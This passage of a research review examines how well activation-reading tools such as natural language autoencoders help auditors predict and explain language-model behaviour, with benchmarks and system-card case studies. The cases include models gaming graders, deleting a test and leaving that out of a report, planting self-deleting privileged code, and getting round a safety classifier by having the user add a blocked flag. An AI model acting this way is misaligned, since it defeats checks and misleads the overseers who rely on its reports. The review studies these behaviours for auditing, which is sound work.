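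Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to find a setting in which the tools would help. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. On short transcripts, they also gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens. Restoring the claims they had filtered out did not change the conclusion.

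### What the tools' outputs left out

To find out why, the researchers examined the NLA's outputs for 479 true claims about Gemma. The outputs almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only three claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token raised this to only 1.2%. On the randomNum example, the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor identify the parameter names as a possible cause, but it still had to infer that they caused the error.

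Weaker clues were more common. A judge that didn't know the labels found at least one clue supporting the proposed link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The clues alone predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding the clues to that predictor's estimates changed the AUC by 0.001. So the descriptions contain relevant information, but nearly all of it duplicates what that predictor gets from the transcript.

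When given the NLA's descriptions, the predictor, Opus 4.8, reversed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones. More than four-fifths of these reversals were to "the edit has no effect". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Opus 4.8 seems to have treated a link's absence from the descriptions as evidence that no link existed.

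Sometimes this inference was right. Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can and can't generate text, so the predictor lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25. The claim was false.

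In another case the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. But the NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. The predictor concluded from these that the default didn't matter and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions may have been accurate, since Gemma could have represented xqc as a famous streamer and still taken the name from the prompt.

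### Whether a hint changed the answer

Bazzani and Mossing built a narrower test of a similar question. They give Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the right option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. They keep the cases where Qwen chooses the marked wrong option, then ask the last question again without the square. The square influenced Qwen if it now answers correctly, but not if it gives the same wrong answer.

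An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar transcripts but asked whether the squares marked right or wrong answers. The text determines the answer, so a tool could pass by recovering the questions and the marks. In Bazzani and Mossing's test, the transcripts in both groups contain a misleading mark and a wrong answer that agrees with it. The groups differ only in what Qwen would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing also matched the 438 cases in each group on difficulty, so that a judge couldn't succeed by assuming Qwen would have got the hard questions wrong anyway.

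Claude Opus 4.8 reads the NLA's description of the last square, along with 48 labelled examples, and estimates the probability that the hint influenced Qwen. The AUC of these estimates rose during the first 100 rounds of the NLA's reinforcement learning. After that, neither further training nor any of the researchers' improvements to the NLA raised it much. Bazzani and Mossing don't compare it with the AUC of a text-only reader. Such a reader might do better than chance by judging which questions a model like Qwen3-8B tends to answer correctly without a hint.

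*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the NLA's descriptions with a linear probe. Its control prompts place the hint on the option that the model would have chosen anyway. On a Gemma model, the probe detected answers that depended on the hint with an AUC of 0.87 on MMLU's exam questions and 0.76 on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The NLA's descriptions did not convey this information, and descriptions from an activation oracle did no better. No tool's text improved a monitor's result by more than 5%. A language model that judged Gemma's transcripts also gained little, so the information wasn't easy to get from the text. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples, so a text classifier with the same training would be a fairer comparison.

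### Why the tools might not have helped

One explanation is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. That depends on how the weights would process the other prompt, which the model does not have to compute while answering the first. Gemma, for example, can answer the prompt about randomNum without representing how it would answer if the parameters were called a and b. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that tools may need access to the weights, or to the circuits that connect activations, to recover how the model's behaviour depends on the prompt.

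The model may not even represent the cause of its behaviour as a reason. The post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a study in which Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show came first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. Its written reasoning mentioned the show's fame. A reader commenting on the post suggests that lists in the training data may usually start with the best show. If so, the model could have learned to favour the first item, and doing so could involve very little processing for a tool to describe.

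But activations contain at least some effects of a prompt's features. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%, although a search found only 113 of 500 responses that acknowledged it. The researchers kept the response fixed, swapped activations between the two prompts, and traced a substantial part of the suggestion's influence to the words of the question and to tokens with little meaning, such as line breaks and punctuation. But they had activations from both prompts, whereas CHIVE's predictors had them from only one. Activations from a single run can contain a suggestion's effect without anything that identifies the suggestion as its cause.

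It's also possible that the information is in the activations and current tools fail to extract it. The probe's success on hints is the best evidence for this. Im and colleagues' results suggest why an NLA might fail. They trained a small module to edit the activations from one of two prompts so that the model would behave as it did with the other. Training the module to match the other prompt's activations recovered 20.4% of the difference in the DeepSeek model's output probabilities, while training it to match the output probabilities recovered 47.8%. So the parts of an activation that matter most for reconstruction aren't necessarily the parts that matter most for behaviour, and an NLA's training rewards only reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues propose training the tools on CHIVE's data. They tried oracles with the kind of extra training that Bauer and colleagues used, without success,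 but that training didn't target this task.

A tool may also add little when the request alone is enough to predict behaviour well. Lek and colleagues had a language model read only an NLA's descriptions and predict whether Gemma-3-27B would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. The predictions scored 84 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages over the three outcomes. The descriptions evidently contain information about behaviour, but someone who read only the request might make the same predictions.

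In CHIVE, the transcript-only predictor still made many mistakes. On transcripts with written reasoning, its AUC was 0.78 for the claims it was unsure about, and the tools still didn't help. But some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much it could have improved. A predictor as weak as Qwen3-8B might gain from the tools, as Qwen3-8B did when it used NLA descriptions to identify the writers of essays.

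Finally, the task may not suit the tools. In CHIVE, the cause of a behaviour is always a feature of the prompt that someone can edit, so the transcript-only predictor has access to it too. In models with planted secrets, by contrast, a tool can succeed by reporting something that appears nowhere in the prompt. In a note published with the post, one of the researchers calls CHIVE a fair test and its result a reason to think less of the tools, but expects more from them where experiments on prompts are difficult. For instance, it's hard to write a realistic test in which a model could kill someone, so it's hard to find out whether the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

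In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues add that auditors often ask what a model believed, not what would have changed its behaviour. An explainer might correctly report that the target represented the user in the hospital message as a doctor, even if the explainer couldn't help predict the effect of deleting the word "hospital". But an auditor who then writes that the target gave technical advice because it took the user for a doctor is making the kind of causal claim that CHIVE tests. The researchers conclude that such claims are only suggestive evidence when they rest on these tools.

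Others defend the tools as a source of hypotheses, which an auditor can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the help of NLAs, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predates those explanations, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that an auditor with a capable language model can think of the right hypothesis more easily than choose it from several.

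These explanations are compatible. The results on hints make poor extraction likely for at least some behaviours, but even an NLA that extracted everything from one run might be unable to identify which feature of the prompt mattered.

### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's claims were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about itself, and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 claims from investigations it had run on itself. Each model read its own transcript and a claim, then answered yes or no. Both improved substantially on new claims and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

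The training also improved predictions about hints, which it had not targeted. In one test, users described a dispute and gave their own opinion of who was in the wrong, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. The untrained Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time. After training, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and in 9% of those where it wouldn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus 4.8. The trained model did less well with hints on exam questions, answering "yes" in 83% of the cases where its answer would change and in 53% of those where it wouldn't.

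This improvement doesn't show that the models can access their own internal states. As a control, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction using the same two models and a single type of hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile. Alternatively, because the behaviour was so varied, both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and an advantage from internal information might appear only with more data.

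A model's predictions about itself can still depend on its own processing. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue were removed. The training answers described the original model, and a penalty kept the new model's behaviour close to the original's, though it still drifted slightly. Where the two models' behaviour differed, the new model's statements matched its own behaviour more often than the original's (79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals). Swapping activations had similar effects on the answers and on the statements about them (a correlation of 0.89). The statements therefore seem to draw on the same internal computation as the answers. This is compatible with the result from CHIVE, because another model could learn to make equally accurate predictions using a different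 computation.

An auditor would gain more from a model that could name causes nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The larger model became better at recognising when a hint had determined its answer (from 59% to 68% accuracy), but the smaller one did not. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations help both people and language models predict what a model will do, though how much depends on the evaluator and on how researchers construct the altered prompts. In CHIVE, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described specific experiments and were often wrong about the outcome.

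## What audits of deployed models have claimed and what supports the claims

Unlike CHIVE's designers, auditors who examine a model before its release usually can't measure the right answer. They have some strange transcripts and want to know what produced them. The audits described here all come from Anthropic, which also built the tools and chose which cases to present. The cases therefore show what such tools can contribute to an audit, but not how often the tools mislead auditors.

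### How Anthropic uses the tools before release

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes three ways of examining activations: sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs (which trace how internal features contribute to an output) and an explainer. Anthropic called the explainer an activation oracle, although nobody asks it questions and it writes 256 tokens about each activation. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic renamed it an activation verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present several of the same investigations as uses of NLAs.

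Some investigations start from the activations. When investigating Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature linked to deception, cheating or a similar concept was unusually active. A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged a transcript in which the model searched the file system for the grading criteria. Anyone reading that transcript would have noticed the search, so the feature was useful mainly for finding the transcript in a large collection.

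Other investigations start from bad behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an investigating agent that looks for conflicts between a model's activations and its stated reasoning. In one transcript, the model described an image that nobody had attached, and a "missing attachment" feature was active while it reasoned. A reader can tell from the transcript that the image is missing, but not whether the model had registered this. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed activation analysis under the reliability of the alignment assessment, as a check on behavioural tests.

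### Replies in Russian to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The explainer's output at the word "next" included "the text opens with Russian", and its output at "sitting" described the message as "broken English, likely translated from Russian".

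Both "next" and "sitting" come before "vodka", so their activations can't carry any trace of the word that might suggest Russia to a reader of the whole message. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the vodka with champagne, the model still answered in Russian. A text-only reader given just "Mom is sleeping in the next" would have little reason to mention Russian, so the prompt is an unlikely source of the explainer's statement.

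The explainer's own knowledge is harder to rule out. The explainer started as an early version of Opus 4.6, and if that version had already learned to associate such English with Russian speakers, the explainer might have made the association itself. The sparse autoencoder only splits an activation into features and lacks a language model's learned associations, so it helps that its feature for Russia also became active at "next".

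Anthropic then applied the explainer to every token of five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Its descriptions included the language of the reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever included another foreign language. An explainer that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern. Testing it on English prompts that received English replies would be a useful further control.

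Because the model settled on a language so early, the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples. This is a strong independent check, because the examples exist whether or not the explainer was right. Finding them doesn't show that they caused the behaviour, though. Showing that would require training a copy of the model without them. The researchers may not have needed an explainer to form the hypothesis either. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours, including this one, to older Claude models, which often guessed the published cause from the description alone.

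### A tool result that the model ignored

A user gave Opus 4.6 a simple calculation whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The system prompt described the tool's output as hidden from the user, but told the model to report results accurately. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. An attribution graph suggested that it was not. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's 492, but more on this earlier result. The NLA's descriptions also suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to it.

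Anyone who can do the arithmetic could guess from the transcript that the model had done it too. The transcript doesn't show when the model did it or how much the tool's result influenced its answer. The evidence for those details comes mainly from the attribution graph. Šekrst and Geld regard such a graph as a hypothesis until someone changes the features and observes the output, because the features belong to a substitute model that researchers trained to imitate the original. In this case, suppressing the feature for 91 should make the model more likely to answer 492.

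The claim about deception has weaker support. Just after "491", the explainer's output included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." But by then the conversation contained both numbers, and someone reading only the text might also call the answer deceptive. In another check, which has the same weakness, the researchers had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message and got replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

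The timing of the NLA's references to deception is more informative. They appeared only at the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. That conclusion depends partly on the absence of such references at earlier tokens.

### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and defined a variable, No_macro_used=True, that did nothing in its script. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the explainer's outputs included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "the grader likely checks Open XML restrictions".

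A reader of the transcript could easily reach the same conclusion, since there are few other reasons to add a false label that does nothing. The remark about file restrictions is more specific, but explainers often produce specific details that are made up. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model did. The closest causal test is Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment with odd and even numbers, in which the reward was explicit in the system prompt.

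In another training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It didn't mention the deletion in its report. The explainer's outputs referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, for example "grading will check this". But the system prompt included a sentence saying that most of the reward depended on the failing tests, and any later token could carry traces of that sentence. Anthropic treats such repetition as solid evidence that a model represents a concept, but here the repetition could come from either worry about a grader or a trace of the prompt.

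The independent check also gave mixed results. Some sparse autoencoder features suggested that the model was aware of breaking a rule, but none suggested awareness of a grader. Anthropic still trusts the explainer and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a feature for graders. That may be right, but if agreement between the two tools supported the finding about the Russian replies, their disagreement here should count against the finding of grader awareness.

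Anthropic looked for reasoning about a grader in tens of thousands of Opus 4.8's training episodes. An NLA described the activations at 50 random tokens in each episode, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions reflected such reasoning. In about 5% of episodes, they did even though neither the prompt nor Opus 4.8's output mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading, Opus 4.8 appeared to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates, which could be too low because the NLA described so few tokens.

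The rates could also be too high. If one flagged description is enough to count an episode, as in the study of evaluation awareness, a false alarm in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of episodes. Cues in the text may also have contributed, since all of these episodes were graded exercises, and a tidy programming task with tests attached looks like one even if the prompt never mentions grades. Researchers could test how much of the 5% such cues explain by having a text-only reader estimate how likely each prompt is to come from a graded exercise.

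### Why use activations when the text might be enough

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA to a follow-up question partly because a verbalizer can infer from only one activation, while the questioned model has the whole conversation. But they concede that a verbalizer could still describe things the activation doesn't contain. Zhao and colleagues' inverter recovered a fair amount of a 64-token passage from one activation, and a language model can infer a good deal from that. Improvements to the tool may also weaken the argument. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that receives 28 layers at once, plus a weighted average of activations from all earlier tokens. It does better than their ordinary NLA on most tests, but it also has more to infer from.

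A follow-up question also relies on the target's honesty, which could matter in cases like one from an early version of Mythos Preview. The model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code that would run with higher privileges and then delete itself. It wrote in a comment that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, but the explainer described it as "cleanup to avoid detection". However, the model had also called its own plan "sneaky", so a reader of the transcript already had reason to be suspicious.

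An explainer can be wrong without being deceptive, and an accurate description may repeat the target model's own justification for its behavior. In another session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model then arranged for the user to add the flag when starting the script. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, but the explainer's description included "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Either tool alone would have given an auditor a more one-sided account. Anthropic reconciles the two results by suggesting that the model represented the workaround as evading a check but not as wrong.

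NLAs can also suggest explanations that nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to discover that Opus 4.6 took an English speaker to be Russian. They also found that simple rewording of the questions changed the scores of the question-answering oracles they trained by up to 10%.

This is a good reason to use an NLA to decide what to test. But Šekrst and Geld point out, using an old distinction from the philosophy of science, that discovering a hypothesis does not justify it. Open-ended reading also leaves a lot of room for coincidence. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces about five million tokens of text. Someone who searches that much text for bad intentions will probably find a few mentions of them. These mentions are evidence only if the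 same search finds fewer in comparable transcripts where nothing went wrong.

### Which control each claim needs

An explainer's statement that "the model thinks the user is a doctor" can support several claims of different strength.

| The auditor claims | Control | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Run the tool on activations from unrelated conversations, or on none | The information may be only a trace of the prompt |
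| The model represents it | Compare the tool with a capable reader of the same text and, if possible, change the model's state while keeping the text fixed | The state may represent something related, such as the topic |
| The model believes it | Use cases where the belief conflicts with its usual surface cues, and check that different decisions depend on it | The belief may not affect the behaviour in question |
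| It caused the behaviour | Change the state or the prompt and count the behaviour, with a random vector or an irrelevant edit for comparison | The change may have had side effects |
| No sign was found | Measure how often the tool detects known cases of the same kind, at the same layers and tokens | The real case may be harder to detect than the known ones |

Showing that a feature caused a behaviour takes an experiment, even when the feature fits the behaviour well. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model searched less, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model tried to do the task by ordinary means.

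### An invented finding

Suppose auditors are examining an assistant that sometimes leaves out the usual warning about mixing sleeping pills with alcohol. They collect 200 replies that lack the warning, all to users who mention a hospital but not their job, like the user coming off a night shift. For 58 of these replies (29%), an NLA describes the user as a doctor. The auditors' draft finding is that the assistant leaves out the warning because it believes these users are doctors.

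The auditors run the NLA on 1,000 ordinary conversations, and it mentions a doctor in 10 of them. The descriptions therefore depend on the activations, which supports the claim that the information is present.

This 1% isn't a reliable false-positive rate for the 200 replies, because most ordinary conversations don't mention hospitals. If it did apply, only about two of the replies would be false alarms. Anthropic's figures on evaluation awareness have the same limitation. Its introduction for general readers reports signs of awareness on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, but ordinary conversations also look less like tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found such signs in about 0.3% of ordinary coding turns and warned that false alarms could be more common when the stakes are higher.

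The auditors therefore collect messages from hospital cleaners, cooks and office staff who state their jobs. The NLA still mentions a doctor for 18% of them, compared with 40% of users who say they are doctors. If these rates also apply to the 200 audited replies, the target represented about half of the users as doctors, because 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 18% = 29%.

| | NLA mentions a doctor | NLA doesn't mention a doctor | Total |
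|---|---|---|---|
| Target took the user for a doctor | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Target did not | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

A mention of a doctor is therefore right in 40 of 58 cases (69%). With the 1% rate, the auditors would have expected nearly all mentions to be right.

To compare the NLA with a text-only reader, the auditors add 200 replies that included the warning. A strong language model given only the users' messages predicts which replies left out the warning with an AUC of 0.74. Adding the NLA's descriptions raises the AUC to 0.75, a difference that chance could easily explain. The auditors therefore can't tell whether the NLA reported the target's conclusion or inferred its own from the word "hospital". They haven't run a test that changes the target's state while keeping the text fixed, which could show that the NLA responds to the state.

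The test of the claim about belief adds "I clean the wards" to the 58 messages. The NLA's descriptions still mention a doctor for 26 of them, probably because the NLA is responding to the topic of hospitals. The other 32 descriptions change as they should, but a person reading the edited messages would also change their answer.

To test the cause, the auditors sample ten replies to each of the 58 messages under each condition. The assistant leaves out the warning in 80% of replies to the original messages, 35% when the user claims to be a cleaner, and 78% when the user adds a sentence about the weather instead, so what users say about their jobs clearly affects whether they get the warning. Subtracting a vector for "the user is a doctor" lowers the rate to 62%, compared with 77% for a random vector, so a direction associated with doctors also has some effect. The auditors got the idea for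 the experiment from the NLA, but they built the vector from their own pairs of prompts, so the evidence doesn't depend on the NLA's output.

The auditors can report that the assistant omits the warning much less often when a user claims to be a cleaner, and that a direction associated with doctors contributes to the omissions. They should leave out claims about what the assistant believed in any particular conversation.

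### Why silence clears a model of little

In the invented audit, the NLA's output doesn't mention a doctor for 142 of the 200 replies, yet the target took the user for a doctor in 60 of those 142 (42%). The auditors should have expected 50% before running the tool, so the lack of a mention lowers the probability only slightly, from 50% to 42%.

Real detection rates can be lower than the 40% in this example. Anthropic reports results for auditing agents tested on the Haiku 3.5 version trained to exploit reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, and agents without one found it less than 3% of the time. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a motive, and an agent with an NLA finds nothing, the auditor should lower the estimate only to about 9%, even if the agent never raises a false alarm.

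An interpretability tool can miss something because of where the auditor applies it. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a fact or a status without disclosing that it had. Descriptions suggesting that Qwen represented the information as invented, such as "mock license records", were about equally likely anywhere in the invented passage, while secret words appeared mostly in descriptions from the start of the assistant's turn. Averaging activations over a longer stretch of text reduces the computation needed to cover long transcripts. It made secret words harder to find, but made fabrications easier to find until the stretch extended beyond the invented passage, so no single setting was best for both.

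The tool may also be unable to report information that is in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned to ignore a secret when trained on a model that had it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name it even when other methods can detect it. If an autoencoder can be too small to have a feature for graders, it may also lack features for other concepts that auditors care about.

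Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's "true thoughts" will clear a model of wrongdoing if the NLA's descriptions don't mention any. Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in CHIVE, when it concluded that a link didn't exist because the NLA's descriptions didn't mention it. Anthropic's account of the search for credentials is more careful. It states that neither the autoencoder nor the explainer gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, which doesn't imply that the model didn't know.

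Finding no misbehavior is also weaker evidence of its absence if the model is good at avoiding detection. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming or engaging in long-term strategic deception. But it also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

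Finding nothing would be far more informative with a tool that caught 95% of cases, since it would lower a 10% suspicion that a model has the problem to about 0.6%. But auditors can measure a detection rate only on models known to have the problem. Researchers usually have to plant the problem in those models, and a planted problem can be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training.
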